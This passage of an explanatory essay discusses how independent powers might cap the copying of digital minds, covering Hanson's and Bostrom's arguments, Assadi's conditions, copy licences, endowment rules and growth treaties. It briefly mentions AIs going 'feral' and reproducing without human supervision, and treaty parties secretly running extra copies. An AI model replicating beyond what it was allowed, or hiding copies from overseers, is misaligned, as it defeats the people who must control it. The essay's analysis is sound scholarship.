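# Limiting replication and expansion without a world government: copy licences, growth treaties, cartels and colonization agreements

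## What is the replication race, and what does "short of a singleton" mean?

A replication race is a competition in which each party copies itself or expands into new territory, because parties that hold back will have a shrinking share of the world's resources. The idea comes from writing on the long-term future and mostly concerns digital minds, which run on computer hardware. A digital mind may be an artificial intelligence or an upload, which engineers would make by scanning a human brain in fine detail and emulating it on a computer. Some writers call uploads "ems", short for emulations. Nobody has made an upload yet, but if somebody does, its owner could copy it, with its memories and professional skills, onto any machine large enough to run it.

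The economist Robin Hanson, in *If Uploads Come First* (1994), worked out what cheap copying would do to population, wages and values. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), concluded from similar premises that only a singleton, a world order with one decision-making power at the top, could keep the resulting competition in check. The alternative would be a limit that independent powers agree on and keep among themselves. A power here is any state, firm, alliance or group of digital minds that can act and defend itself without another's permission.

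Something like a replication race may have happened before. Guive Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* interprets the spread of farming this way. Farmers got more food from the same area of land than hunter-gatherers did, so their populations grew larger and they tended to win fights over land. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers migrated, died or took up farming. Early farmers were worse fed and had more disease than the people they displaced, and most people would probably not have chosen the change if they had been given the choice.

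### How copying removes the brakes on population

People today could have far more children than they do. Bostrom points out that a man who wanted as many offspring as possible would donate all the sperm he could to sperm banks, and hardly anyone does. Human desires evolved under older conditions and have not adapted to present ones. Biology also limits reproduction, since a couple can produce only about one child a year, and the child takes about a decade and a half to reach sexual maturity. Income per head rises only while the economy grows faster than the population. Human desires and biology have kept population growth slow enough for average incomes to rise for two centuries, although the economist Thomas Malthus expected population growth to absorb any extra income.

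Copying removes the biological limit on how fast a population can grow, because a copy is an adult from its first moment and knows everything the original knew. Bostrom estimates that an upload population could double in days or less.

Uploading weakens the limited wish for offspring less directly, since being able to copy does not make anyone want copies. But a few will want them, and their share of the population will grow. Suppose that 999 uploads out of 1,000 never copy themselves, while one does so every year and all its copies do the same. After ten years that lineage numbers 1,024 and makes up about half the population. After twenty years it numbers over a million, and the 999 abstainers are about a tenth of one percent. The same process is slow among humans. Both authors mention the Hutterites, a religious group in North America whose families have averaged about nine children, and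 who are still a small minority. Hanson adds that copying passes on a parent's values much more reliably than upbringing does, so the copies of an upload that likes copying will like it too.

He also argues that an upload who is indifferent to having company might still agree to be copied if somebody else puts up the money, since a trained copy can start work at once and repay a loan for its own hardware. In his account, the remaining limits are economic and political: how fast factories can make hardware, who pays for it, and who tries to stop the copying.

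If nobody stops this replication, the population grows until resources run short. The result is a Malthusian state, in which average income is close to the cost of staying alive. For a digital mind, that cost is mostly the rent on the hardware that runs it. Bostrom notes that a welfare programme guaranteeing every upload a minimum income would soon go bankrupt if copying were unrestricted, however fast the economy grew.

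### Why space does not solve the problem

An obvious reply is that the universe is very large. Bostrom answers it in a footnote, and the calculation is short enough to give in full. No expansion can outrun light, so the most that a civilization can reach after *t* years is a sphere with a radius of *t* light years. The volume of a sphere grows with the cube of its radius. If matter fills space evenly, the resources within reach therefore grow as *t*³. (Bostrom gives *t*², which is the rate at which new resources arrive: each year adds a thin shell, and the area of the shell grows with the square of the radius.) A population that doubles every year grows as 2 to the power *t*. Taking year 10 as the starting point:

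| Year | Resources in reach | Population | Resources per mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 15 | 3.4 | 32 | about 1/9 |
| 20 | 8 | 1,024 | 1/128 |
| 30 | 27 | 1,048,576 | about 1/39,000 |

Slower copying only postpones the shortage of matter. The ratio of *t*³ to a steadily doubling population peaks after about 4.3 doubling times, then falls. The peak comes in the fifth year if the population doubles yearly, and after about 430 years if it doubles once a century, which is still very soon on the scale of interstellar travel. No actual population would follow the table to its last row, because minds cannot run without hardware. The figures show how soon the supply of matter, rather than the speed of copying, would limit growth.

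The short run is less clear-cut, because factories can multiply too. *Book Review*, Scott Alexander's Slate Star Codex post on Hanson's later book *The Age of Em* (2016), quotes an estimate that present-day machine shops take roughly one to three months to produce machines equal in mass and value to those they contain, and that an economy of uploads might double every month, week or day. Production could then grow exponentially alongside the population for as long as raw materials lasted. Whether incomes held up in that period would depend on how many copies people chose to make, and on what terms. The cubic limit applies later, however much manufacturing improves.

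### What a limit would be for

A cap is an agreed or imposed upper limit on copies, hardware, energy use or territory. Its most direct purpose would be to keep income from falling to subsistence. How far income would fall without a cap is uncertain, even on Hanson's assumptions. Bayesian Investor's *the age of em* (2016), a blog review of Hanson's book, notes that wages "somewhat close to" subsistence could mean 50 percent or 1 percent above it, and that the difference matters. It reads Hanson as hinting at the larger figure. In the 1994 paper, Hanson did not expect uploads to become as poor as possible, because lineages that copied recklessly would lose wealth to those that invested. But he expected uploads to give up "frills" that add nothing to long-run productivity.

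The other harm concerns what kind of mind survives. Bostrom illustrates it with two scenarios, which he does not offer as forecasts. In "The Mindless Outsourcers", uploads can hire specialised software modules for arithmetic, then for language, then for decisions about their own lives. Those who outsource more are more efficient, and thinking for oneself becomes a kind of hobby. The result may be a rich and technically brilliant society in which nobody is conscious. Bostrom concedes that minds combining roughly the abilities a human has might prove most efficient, but he sees no good reason to count on it. In "All-Work-And-No-Fun", the workers stay conscious, but humour, love, games and art disappear because constant drudgery earns more.

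A cap on the number of minds would reduce the harm to income, because fewer minds would share the same resources. It would do much less about the harm from selection, since efficient minds could still replace less efficient ones under the cap. Bostrom's proposals for steering selection therefore go beyond limits on copying, and include taxing outsourcing and subsidising the kinds of mind that people value.

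The competition is a race because shares of the world's wealth also matter. Bostrom describes two ways of losing it. The minds he values might lose all their resources and die out, or they might live on undisturbed, with their property intact, while their share shrinks towards nothing. He counts the second outcome as a disaster too, because matter and energy that could have supported worthwhile lives would go to something else. Hanson is untroubled by the same outcome. He writes that people who do not want to be copied should get used to "leaving a rich but marginalized lineage".

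### The case that crowded lives are good lives

People disagree about whether anyone needs caps at all. Hanson holds that a world of vast numbers of digital minds near subsistence could be a good one. In *Lift Up Your Eyes*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, he answers people who ask why the prospect doesn't horrify him. He argues that poor people do smile, and that most lives in poor societies are well worth living. A poor upload would also escape much of the misery of human poverty, because it need never go hungry or fall ill, and a virtual palace costs little more to display than a virtual hut. And an upload that makes copies presumably prefers many poorer copies to one rich one, much as parents accept the expense of children. In *Robin's answers to my three questions* (Econlib, 2016), he rated possible futures from 0 for the worst to 10 for the best. He gave 2 to a future in which humans never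 build any form of AI and eventually die out naturally, and 5 to one that reaches the age of uploads, with a decent chance of going further. He added that these ratings reflected personal values, on which he claimed no expertise.

Hanson noted that near-subsistence incomes were normal for almost all humans until a few centuries ago. The economist Bryan Caplan, criticising the book on Econlib, replied that no middle-class parent would be comforted to hear this about their child's future, and that Hanson greatly overstated how well uploads would live.

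In his review, Alexander grants that the uploads may be happy working eighteen hours a day, since employers will have copied the people who feel that way. But he objects that contentment produced by such selection is little evidence that the things we care about have survived. He imagines a spectrum from present-day humans, through uploads with leisure and then uploads without it, to what he calls the Ascended Economy, in which automated firms make goods for other automated firms and no person benefits.

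Bayesian Investor, in a later post on Bostrom's scenarios, is less worried about endless work, arguing that designers could make minds that enjoy working without losing much else of value. The post treats the slow loss of many small human traits as harder to deal with, because incentives encourage the loss at each step.

Hanson's defence seems strongest against the objection that uploads would be poor. If someone is glad to be alive, low income alone is a weak reason to say they should not exist. The defence has little force against the outsourcing scenario, which ends with nobody left to be glad. So someone who accepts everything Hanson says about poor but happy uploads could stop demanding a cap on their numbers and still want some restraint on what competition does to minds.

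### What counts as a singleton

Someone must impose either kind of restraint, or many parties must agree to it. Hanson observed in 1994 that without a world government, or strong agreements among many states, a national ban would only delay uploads until another country developed them.

Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* (2005) defines a singleton as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". The agency must be able to prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and must effectively control the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. A world republic, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine that stays almost invisible in daily life could qualify. The definition is narrower than "world government" in one respect, because a government of the whole Earth is not a singleton if independent space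 colonies lie within reach.

The concept of a singleton is broad in other respects. The 2004 paper includes among its possible forms a stable alliance of leading powers and a widely shared moral code that provides for its own enforcement. The 2005 note explains how such a code could take hold. Followers of the code must favour one another. Once enough agents have adopted it and can check on one another well enough, outsiders do better by joining, and eventually everyone joins. If the code is detailed enough to coordinate behaviour across the whole world, Bostrom counts the code and its followers together as one agency, even though no office or army stands above them.

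If this definition is broad enough to count any agreement that lasts and works as a singleton, the claim that only a singleton can restrain competition becomes almost empty. A narrower test is more useful, under which an arrangement is short of a singleton as long as its members can still leave it and defend themselves. They need both abilities, because a legal right to withdraw is of little use to a member that the others could then crush. Suppose ten powers together hold all the world's hardware and agree to a cap on copies. The agreement is a treaty if each power keeps its own forces and can resign, but they have built a singleton if they hand their weapons to a joint command that can stop any of them from resigning. An alliance that no member can leave but that still has independent rivals is one larger power, not a singleton.

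The line between a singleton and an arrangement short of one is not sharp. Assadi cannot say whether the United States under the Articles of Confederation, between 1781 and 1789, was one state or many. He applies the sociologist Max Weber's criterion, by which other organisations may use force only as far as the state permits, and finds that it does not settle the matter. Asking whether members could leave and defend themselves hardly settles it either, because the thirteen states kept their own militias but had declared their union perpetual. A worldwide confederation like it would be just as hard to classify.

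People still have reasons to stop short of a singleton. Bostrom, who thinks one will more likely than not form eventually, warns that if a singleton goes bad, a whole civilization goes bad with it, and no rival is left to overtake it, take in its refugees or serve as a better example. The drawback of leaving members free to quit an agreement is that a member strong enough to quit is usually also strong enough to risk defection, which is breaking the agreed limit, openly or in secret, while still a party to it.

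Small groups do manage such agreements. Assadi cites the fishers of Alanya in Turkey, who in the 1970s limited the number of fishing licences, drew lots for numbered fishing spots and moved along one spot each day. They monitored and enforced the rules themselves, without an outside authority. They could also see each other's boats, and nobody could quickly add a large number of new ones.

Five arrangements might limit replication while leaving their members independent. Copy licences would require a permit to start running another copy of a digital mind. In a supply cartel, the owners of copies, or a copy clan (all the copies descended from one original mind), would limit how many copies they added to the market so that each copy earned more. Under a growth treaty, rival powers would accept a common ceiling on copies, hardware or energy use. A club of major powers would restrain its own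 members and use their combined power against newcomers, meaning parties that did not exist or did not matter when the members agreed the limit. Colonization agreements would determine, before anyone arrives, who may settle which parts of space and how fast.

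## Can separate powers restrain themselves without being outgrown?

All five arrangements leave several independent powers in place, and Bostrom's 2004 paper contains an argument that would defeat them all. He allows that one power might govern its own population well. A state of uploads, for example, could cap copying at home, tax the outsourcing of thought and keep its citizens' lives worth living. But he worries about neighbouring powers, which need not do any of this.

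### Why only a singleton might do

The argument has four steps:

1. Restraint lowers a power's productivity. A policy that protects less efficient minds or activities gives up some output, unless it happens to be the most productive policy anyway.
2. A less productive power grows more slowly than rivals that care only about growth.
3. Faster growth eventually turns into dominance. The restrained power becomes marginal, dies out or drops its restraint in order to keep up.
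4. Selection therefore returns one level up. The restrained power had stopped it among its own inhabitants, and now it operates among the powers.

Bostrom adds that a power that expects to lose ground may give up its restraint well before any rival has overtaken it. A singleton has no rivals, so it can produce less than it could without being overtaken.

He concludes that if undirected competition would destroy what people value, only a singleton could prevent that. He does not claim to know that competition would do so, and he treats whether anyone should work towards a singleton now as a separate question.

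### How long a head start lasts

Bostrom expects the "long run" to be quite short among uploads, but he does no calculation. A rough one is easy. Suppose that a restrained power starts with *R* times the resources of an unrestrained rival, and that its growth rate is lower by *d* a year, with both rates compounding continuously. After *t* years the ratio between them has fallen to *R* × e^(−*dt*). The two are equal when that ratio reaches 1, which happens after

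*t* = ln(*R*) / *d* years.

If the restrained power starts with a lead of 99 to 1 and its rival's growth rate is higher by 0.10 a year (roughly ten percentage points), the rival catches up after about 46 years. If the restrained power stops growing and its rival doubles every month, the same lead lasts about 6.6 months. These figures and the others in the table are illustrations, not forecasts.

| Head start | Gap of 0.01 a year | Gap of 0.10 a year | Restrained power stands still, rival doubles monthly |
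|---|---|---|---|
| 9 to 1 | 220 years | 22 years | 3.2 months |
| 99 to 1 | 460 years | 46 years | 6.6 months |
| 999 to 1 | 691 years | 69 years | 10 months |

Narrowing the growth gap helps more than enlarging the lead. In the middle column, a lead of 999 to 1 lasts only 23 years longer than one of 99 to 1, whereas cutting the gap to a tenth makes any lead last ten times as long. So a power that wants to stay restrained should worry more about how much growth it gives up than about the size of its lead. Its share also keeps falling after parity. After another 46 years at a gap of 0.10, the power that began with 99 percent of the resources has 1 percent.

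The calculation assumes that both powers can keep growing at steady rates. But a rival that doubles monthly would soon run short of factories or raw materials. Once everything within reach has an owner, a power can add to its holdings only by buying from others or robbing them.

### Does restraint have to slow a power down?

That depends on what they restrain. A cap on copies limits how many minds share a power's wealth, but that wealth may still grow as fast as before. Bostrom made this point himself ten years later in *Superintelligence* (2014), using a simple model of clans that start with different amounts of property and choose their own policies. A clan that reproduces without limit ends up in a Malthusian state, after which its numbers can rise only as fast as its resources. Another clan's members become richer because its population grows more slowly than its capital. If property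 is secure and nobody redistributes it, the clans that save the most gradually come to own most of the economy.

In that model, a clan can limit its numbers and still win, as long as it lives frugally. It falls behind when it spends resources on leisure, art, and the upkeep of minds that don't support themselves. But a restrained power would want to protect those things.

How quickly a power loses its lead depends on how much of its earnings it spends. Suppose every power earns 10 percent a year on its wealth. One that reinvests everything grows at 10 percent, and one that spends a fifth of its earnings on the lives it values grows at 8 percent. If the spender starts with 99 times the other's wealth, this gap of 2 percentage points lets the other catch up in about 230 years. If the spender used all its earnings this way, the gap would be 10 points and the other would catch up in about 46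 years.

Good policy could narrow the gap further. Bostrom prefers a tax on outsourcing to a ban because, under a tax, people would still outsource the tasks where it brings the greatest returns. He also notes that minds or machines with no inner life of value can be useful to those that have one. For example, robots that feel nothing could increase total wealth, even if they took a share of it.

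A cap on copies may still slow growth in a way that the clan model leaves out. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom suggests that an owner who supplies both skill and capital may earn a better return than one who can only invest. He is writing about humans who would own capital but be less skilled than the machines around them. The same could be true of a power that refuses to add skilled copies while its rivals make millions. Restraint probably slows growth, but perhaps only slightly. The formula still gives a date for parity however small the gap is, unless growth ends first.

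### Does the faster grower end up in charge?

History offers some support for the idea that one country could outgrow the others. Assadi notes that the industrial revolution took Britain from about 1 percent of world output to about 15 percent, and from the margins of politics to a leading position. He suggests that a future acceleration confined to one country might take it from 15 percent to 95, which could be enough for world conquest.

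A coalition with 5 percent of the world's wealth could still perhaps hold off one with the other 95 percent. By his estimate, North Korea's economy is about a twentieth the size of South Korea's, yet its nuclear weapons and the artillery within range of Seoul give it far more than a twentieth of the influence. The outcome depends on weapons as well as growth, so a poorer coalition would lose this protection if the richer one learned to block missiles.

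When holding territory costs much less than taking it, the holder has a defensive advantage. Assadi's example is the Andaman Islands in the Indian Ocean. For a long time the farmers who were displacing hunter-gatherers elsewhere lacked the ships to reach the most isolated islands. The Andamanese did not have to farm, or agree on anything with farmers, to keep their way of life, and some of them still live by hunting and gathering. Their protection weakened when navigation improved, and they could do nothing about that. A power that relied on a similar barrier would be betting that nobody would ever find a way across it. (Some writers hope that distances in space will provide a better one.)

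Strong defences would also have to protect a restrained power from less obvious losses. Bostrom worries that the more efficient side might take property through many small thefts, or by influencing governments to pass laws in its favour. He expects the less efficient side to lose more than it takes, because it produces less. Even perfect defences would not stop rivals from taking whatever nobody owns yet, so the restrained power's share could still shrink.

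Assadi mentions an argument that patient groups could compete as hard as anyone until they are safe, and only then pursue what they value. This works only if they are willing to delay consumption for a very long time.

### Does selection act on whole powers?

Many modern practices seem to put a country at a disadvantage. Assadi's example, which he admits is controversial, is that many countries restrict nuclear energy more heavily than fossil fuels, although it is generally safer. The resulting pollution leads to lost working hours and medical bills, yet these countries have survived. He argues that technology now changes too quickly for selection to eliminate them. By the time one set of institutions has begun to win, conditions have changed and a different set has the advantage. If technology eventually stops changing, selection will have enough time to eliminate countries with disadvantageous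 practices.

Among digital minds, one competitor may soon outgrow the rest. If it doubles every month, it can displace them before anyone invents something that changes how they compete.

*The Selfish Machine*, a philosophy paper on AI and natural selection, raises a different doubt by arguing that when intelligent agents do the selecting, they can choose the traits they want, as breeders of domestic animals do. Even a ruthlessly competitive market need not produce selfish AIs if customers want docile ones. The paper makes an exception for AIs that go "feral" and reproduce without human supervision, which it considers a grave danger. This exception is what matters for Bostrom's argument, because a government can act as the breeder for the minds within its borders, but nobody does that for governments themselves.

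Foresight could also help prevent a race. Bostrom uses it to explain why powers would drop their restraint early, but a power that can foresee being outgrown can presumably also foresee that every power would be worse off if they all raced. That gives it a reason to look for an agreement before racing.

### Assadi's three conditions

In what Assadi calls an "evolutionary future", competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. Bostrom sees only one way to prevent this, but Assadi describes three conditions, any of which could in principle do so. A world government could forbid practices that bring an advantage but that nobody wants. With strong multilateral coordination, separate actors could forbid them by agreement. With a strong defensive advantage, each actor could ignore its competitors and would not need an agreement.

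He is not confident in any of them. Bostrom expects a singleton to form partly because human societies have grown from bands to states and international bodies. Assadi accepts the trend but points out that no state has ever ruled the whole world. A state that did so for a million years and then broke up would still have ruled for only a tiny part of the time the Earth can support life. In his 2005 note, Bostrom allowed that surveillance and control over minds might make a singleton permanently stable. Assadi reports that Hanson suspects a government without competitors would rot.

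Recent writers on AI disagree about how many powers to expect. *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026) calls the usual picture of a single titanic mind almost certainly wrong. The blog post *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) contrasts a future where one AI controls everything with one where many AIs reach a rough equilibrium, and calls its speculations about the second highly uncertain. Neither view settles whether separate powers can restrain themselves, because many minds could live under one government, and many independent powers could still race each other.

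Assadi turns his conditions into a formula for readers who are willing to put numbers on them. If an evolutionary future is unavoidable when all three are missing, its probability cannot be lower than the probability that all three are missing:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the other two)

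If the probabilities are 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, which are arbitrary values, their product is 0.21, so someone with those beliefs should put the chance of an evolutionary future at 21 percent or more. The chance could be higher because a world government might exist and do nothing about competition. Assadi also adjusts for the chance that humanity dies out, or loses control to AIs, before any of this happens. If that chance is 10 percent, the 21 percent falls to about 19 percent.

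The last two factors depend on the earlier answers. Whatever keeps states from forming a world government, such as deep distrust, may also keep them from coordinating. Someone who thinks coordination is generally likely might therefore think it much less likely in a world where attempts at a common government had failed. The formula also assumes that nothing else could prevent an evolutionary future. Anyone who expects patient powers to prevail in the long run, or restraint to bring no disadvantage, would reject that assumption, and the 21 percent would no longer be a lower bound.

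### What the fishers of Alanya had that rival powers lack

Arrangements short of a singleton depend mostly on the middle factor, coordination. The ecologist Garrett Hardin gave the classic pessimistic account of it in *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968), an essay about resources that many people share. Each user gets the whole benefit of taking more, but the harm is spread across everyone, so selfish users take too much. Copying has the same structure, because whoever makes a copy keeps its earnings but leaves fewer resources per mind. Hardin assumed that only a state could solve the problem, either by managing the resource or by dividing it into private property and enforcing the owners' rights.

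The political scientist Elinor Ostrom answered him in *Governing the Commons* (1990) with cases in which the users had solved the problem themselves. Farmers in Switzerland and Japan, for instance, have protected common land for centuries without relying on the state. Another of her cases is the Alanya fishery, which limited licences and rotated boats daily between numbered spots. Assadi reports that the fishers spaced the spots so that a boat at one did not interfere with the catch at the next, and that each boat fished every spot over the year.

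Rotating the fishing spots seems especially clever. Everybody got the best spots in turn, so nobody had to accept a permanently worse share, and a good day's catch didn't become a lasting advantage. It also helped with policing, because a boat in the wrong place would be taking somebody else's turn.

Rival powers would find most of this hard to copy. They cannot take turns owning a continent or a chip factory, because whoever holds it can use it to grow stronger and then refuse to give it up. A power can also run extra copies in secret, and these may give it the means to make still more, whereas a fisher who cheats just catches more fish. Licences kept extra boats out of the Alanya fishery, but a newcomer to the replication race can start without one. The fishers also lived inside a state. They didn't need the Turkish police to run their rota, but they also didn't have to worry that a neighbour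 would build up a military force.

States sometimes coordinate without a government above them. Assadi cites the campaign to limit CFCs, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. But CFCs were only one group of chemicals, whereas a limit on growth would hold back the source of each party's strength, which makes promises hard to trust. Assadi imagines two countries that agree one of them would have a 60 percent chance of winning a war. They could avoid the war by giving that country 60 percent of the disputed resources. But the extra resources would make it stronger, and nothing would stop it from demanding more. A growth treaty between unequal powers would have the same problem if it left one of them growing faster than the other.

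### When a strong agreement becomes a singleton

Permanent promises would solve this. Bostrom imagines a war among shifting coalitions of advanced minds that can prove they have bound themselves to one side for good, perhaps by letting others scan them or by altering their own motives. Minds that value more than growth could bargain for a place in the coalition that eventually wins, and because its members could not change sides, they would be safe for ever. Bostrom observes that such an alliance would in effect be a global regime enforcing basic laws on its members, which makes it a kind of singleton.

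Limiting growth without a singleton is therefore difficult. If members can leave the agreement, one may do so as soon as it would benefit from growing alone, but an agreement that no member can ever leave may already be a singleton.

Bostrom reached a similar conclusion in *Superintelligence* when he considered treaties between powers that already have advanced AI. He says some treaties need only a way to detect cheating, because each party knows the others will withdraw if it cheats. Others need an enforcer, particularly when cheating would bring a decisive lead, an advantage so large that the others can no longer punish or resist the leader. The parties could jointly design an independent agency, perhaps made up of what he and Carl Shulman later called treaty bots, and give it enough force to overrule any of them. But he concludes that an agency able to do that on matters of vital security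 would in effect be a singleton.

A treaty limiting replication seems workable without an enforcer if growth is slow compared with the time it takes to notice cheating, but much less so if growth is fast. A party whose growth rate secretly exceeds the others' by 0.10 a year gains about 22 percent on them in two years. If they catch it then, they can still withdraw and grow too, and that threat might be enough to deter cheating. A party that doubles monthly while the others stand still grows eightfold relative to them in three months, and by then the threat of withdrawal may no longer deter it.

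Even parties that would all gain from a treaty may fail to agree on how to share the gains. Bostrom points out in the same chapter that some AIs might be able to bind themselves irrevocably and prove it. The first to do so could announce that it will refuse any deal that gives it less than 99 percent of the benefit, leaving the others to choose between 1 percent and nothing. The others might protect themselves by committing in advance to reject unfair offers, but parties with incompatible commitments could end up with no agreement, or at war. He hopes a shared idea of fairness would help them agree. He thinks that if they did reach a treaty that settled all the important global problems, a singleton could appear almost immediately in a world that had started with many powers.

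Part of the dilemma depends on how a singleton is defined. Bostrom counts it as a singleton if all advanced cultures come to hold fundamentally the same values, even without a common government. Assadi discusses converging preferences as something that would help separate actors coordinate, and the two could be describing the same world. If the test is whether members can leave and defend themselves, powers that could quit but don't want to do not form a singleton. The dilemma is then less severe, because an agreement can be strong even when its members are able to leave.

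An agreement may still not last. One with a 1 percent chance of collapsing each year has about a 37 percent chance of surviving a century and about a 1 in 23,000 chance of surviving a thousand years. But a collapse need not be final if the powers can negotiate again before any of them has a decisive lead. With a growth-rate gap of 0.10 per year, ten years without an agreement would multiply the faster power's relative size by about 2.7, which may leave the others strong enough to bargain, whereas ten months in which one power doubled monthly and the rest stood still would multiply it by about 1,000.

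Powers that expect growth of that kind should negotiate before it starts. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* likewise argues that agreements to share power after artificial general intelligence are feasible only if people work on them in advance. Artificial general intelligence here means AI that can do nearly all the work humans do.

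## How would licences to copy digital minds work?

A power could limit copying on its own territory by introducing copy licences, without waiting for a treaty. It would decide how many to issue and on what conditions. There are no digital minds to license yet, so the evidence comes from economic reasoning, old proposals to license human births, and China's limits on family size.

### Votes, benefits and bad lives

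In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) give three reasons for regulating AI reproduction, though they call all their propositions tentative.

The first is voting. If someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support a cause, a democracy must either regulate their production or give up the rule of one person, one vote. For example, a party might have the support of 1 percent of a country's 50 million voters. If those 500,000 supporters are uploads who double their number every month while nobody else copies, they can outvote everyone else by the end of the seventh month.

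They also argue that a universal safety net, such as a basic income, would need limits on reproduction in the short run, whereas human populations raise the problem only in the very long run. Suppose that output doubles every year, which would be extraordinary by present standards, and that the population of digital minds doubles every month. After a year there is twice as much output and 4,096 times as many minds, so income per head has fallen 2,048-fold. Even if income per head began at a thousand times the guaranteed minimum, the guarantee would absorb all output after about 11 months, or about 22 months if it began at a million times the minimum.

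The guarantee would also add to the growth, because a copy that could not earn enough to rent its hardware could pay the rent from its benefits. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) describes claims to transfer payments under Malthusian growth as "effectively insatiable".

The remaining reason is the welfare of the new minds. Most human parents care about their children, but a firm or state that makes digital minds for profit or power may not care about them at all. These minds could have bad lives because their owners mistreat them or because their design makes them miserable.

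These problems need different remedies. A cap on the number of copies would protect the safety net, but it wouldn't help licensed copies who live in misery. A government could deal with the voting problem without a cap by refusing new copies a vote or changing how they are represented. Hanson notes that a large family of copies would have obvious candidates to represent it in a legislature. The advantage of a licence is that it can carry conditions, so one permit system could limit the number of copies and set rules for who pays for them and how they must be treated.

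### What the licence counts

A regulator would have to decide what one licence allows, and each of the obvious answers leaves a gap.

| One licence covers | How a holder could stretch it |
|---|---|
| One copy running at a time | Run it faster, or keep deleting and replacing it |
| One act of copying | Run the new copy faster |
| A fixed amount of computing time | Divide it among many slow minds |

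If licences limited only the number of copies, a firm could use as much of the world's hardware as it would without them by running fewer, faster minds. A digital mind can think faster on better hardware, and Shulman and Bostrom expect speeds thousands of times the human one to be possible. They cite Hanson's estimate that doubling a mind's speed would take close to double the hardware, up to speeds well above human. On that estimate, one mind running a thousand times faster than a human would use about as much hardware as a thousand minds at human speed. It would also live through a thousand years of experience in one calendar year.

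An owner could also get round a limit on the number of copies running at once by deleting and replacing them. Shulman and Bostrom point out that an owner can delete an outdated mind and immediately replace it with a fully trained one, and that economic pressure would favour doing this often. An owner who replaced a mind every day could run 365 minds a year on a single licence, each living for one day.

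Counting acts of copying would close this gap, but the regulator would have to exempt backups. An upload whose hardware is destroyed in a fire should presumably be restored even without a permit. This exemption would give people a reason to report accidents that never happened, restore the backup and keep the original running elsewhere.

A limit on computing time covers both speed and replacement, and it restricts the resource that would run short. But the holder of an allowance could slow a mind running at 1,000 times human speed down to human speed and use the hardware saved to run 999 others, which would bring back the voting problem. Better software would also fit more minds into the same allowance. Computing time seems the best basis for the main limit, but a government that used it would still need a separate register of who may vote and claim benefits.

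### Boulding's birth certificates

The idea of tradable birth licences goes back to the economist Kenneth Boulding, who proposed them for humans in 1964. *Population Policy through Tradable Procreation Entitlements* (De la Croix and Gosseries, 2006) quotes his plan at length. Each girl approaching maturity would receive a certificate for about 2.2 children, or whatever number kept the population stable. The unit would be the "deci-child", and ten of them would entitle a woman to one legal child. She could buy units, inherit them or receive them as gifts. Boulding admitted that people only laughed at the scheme, but he thought it combined the least social control needed to stabilise the population with the most individual liberty. He also expected it to reduce inequality, because the rich would buy licences, have many children and become poorer, while the poor would sell theirs.

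Later writers adjusted the details. David Heer suggested in 1975 that the government should buy licences on the market to offset births that took place without one. He also proposed giving a mother whose child died before eighteen enough units to have another. Herman Daly preferred to issue licences at birth and let people leave them in their wills. The philosopher Patrick Suppes proposed a simpler version in which each person has one birthright, so a couple can have two children without buying more.

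De la Croix and Gosseries tested Boulding's claim about inequality with a model in which parents choose how many children to have and how much to spend on educating each. They fitted it to data from 158 countries, where the average was 1.38 children per person (half the number per woman). They then simulated a market in which every country received the same number of licences per head.

With a target of 1.2 children per person, licences were cheap. Poor countries still had more children than rich ones, so they had to buy licences from the rich countries. With a target of 1.0, licences cost more than twice as much, and poor countries had fewer children than rich ones and earned money by selling their spare licences. Boulding's prediction therefore held only when the limit was strict. Giving poor countries licences in proportion to their existing birth rates, rather than in equal shares, raised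 their gains by about half.

The model assumes that fines are high enough to deter every breach, so it cannot show how well people would comply.

### Who should get the licences?

Boulding's certificates can keep a human population stable because parents die. Digital minds need not die, so giving each the right to one replacement would not stop their population from growing. If every mind, including each new copy, had the right to make one copy and used it within a day, the population would grow by its original size every day and be 366 times as large after a year. A regulator would therefore have to fix the total number of licences, and could raise it only as resources grew. It could divide each new batch equally among existing minds, but new copies could not come with new licences.

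The regulator could instead auction the licences. De la Croix and Gosseries note that how an auction affects inequality depends largely on how the regulator spends the proceeds. Digital minds raise another difficulty, because a copy can earn money from its first day and a buyer may want it more for its earnings than for its companionship.

Suppose that under a cap a copy can earn 150 a year and costs 50 a year to run. The right to run it is worth up to 100 a year, or about 2,000 as a lump sum if the interest rate is 5 percent. A copy that starts with a 2,000 loan for its own licence owes 100 a year in interest and keeps 50, which just covers its running costs, so it is as poor as it would have been with no cap. The cap has raised wages, but the gain has gone to whoever received the licence first. This is a strong argument for giving licences out in equal shares, or for forbidding owners to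 charge a copy for the licence it runs on.

Trading also affects which minds get copied, because tradable licences will tend to go to whoever expects to earn most from them. Hanson expects investors to look for capable people with the most extreme and pliable values, since their copies would be the most likely to repay their loans. A cap with tradable licences would therefore limit the number of minds but speed up the selection it was partly meant to restrain. A ban on trading would slow this selection, but the licences of people who don't want copies would go unused or be sold in secret. A regulator might do better to allow trading but limit the share of licences that one copy clan may hold.

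### Making the creator pay

An endowment rule would let anyone make a copy if they first gave it enough capital to live on. At 5 percent interest, a copy that costs 50 a year to run would need an endowment of 1,000. A power with total wealth of a billion could then support at most a million endowed copies, and if its wealth doubled in a year, its population could at most double. The rule would protect the safety net without anyone having to set a limit on the number of copies, because whoever created a mind would pay for it and other people's share of the world's wealth would stay the same.

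The endowment would have to stay locked up. Otherwise a copy could pass it on to a copy of its own, and one payment of 1,000 would cover an unlimited line of descendants, each left penniless after making the next. The endowment might also be too small. If the interest rate fell to 2.5 percent, 1,000 would yield only 25 a year, and the copy would have to work or apply for benefits after all.

The rule would not solve the voting problem either, since a rich faction could buy voters at 1,000 apiece. It would also forbid the loan-funded copies that Hanson has in mind, which could pay off their debts and still be glad to exist. Its supporters would have to argue that protecting everyone else's income matters more, or that too many such loans would go wrong once wages had fallen.

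### What to do with an unlicensed copy

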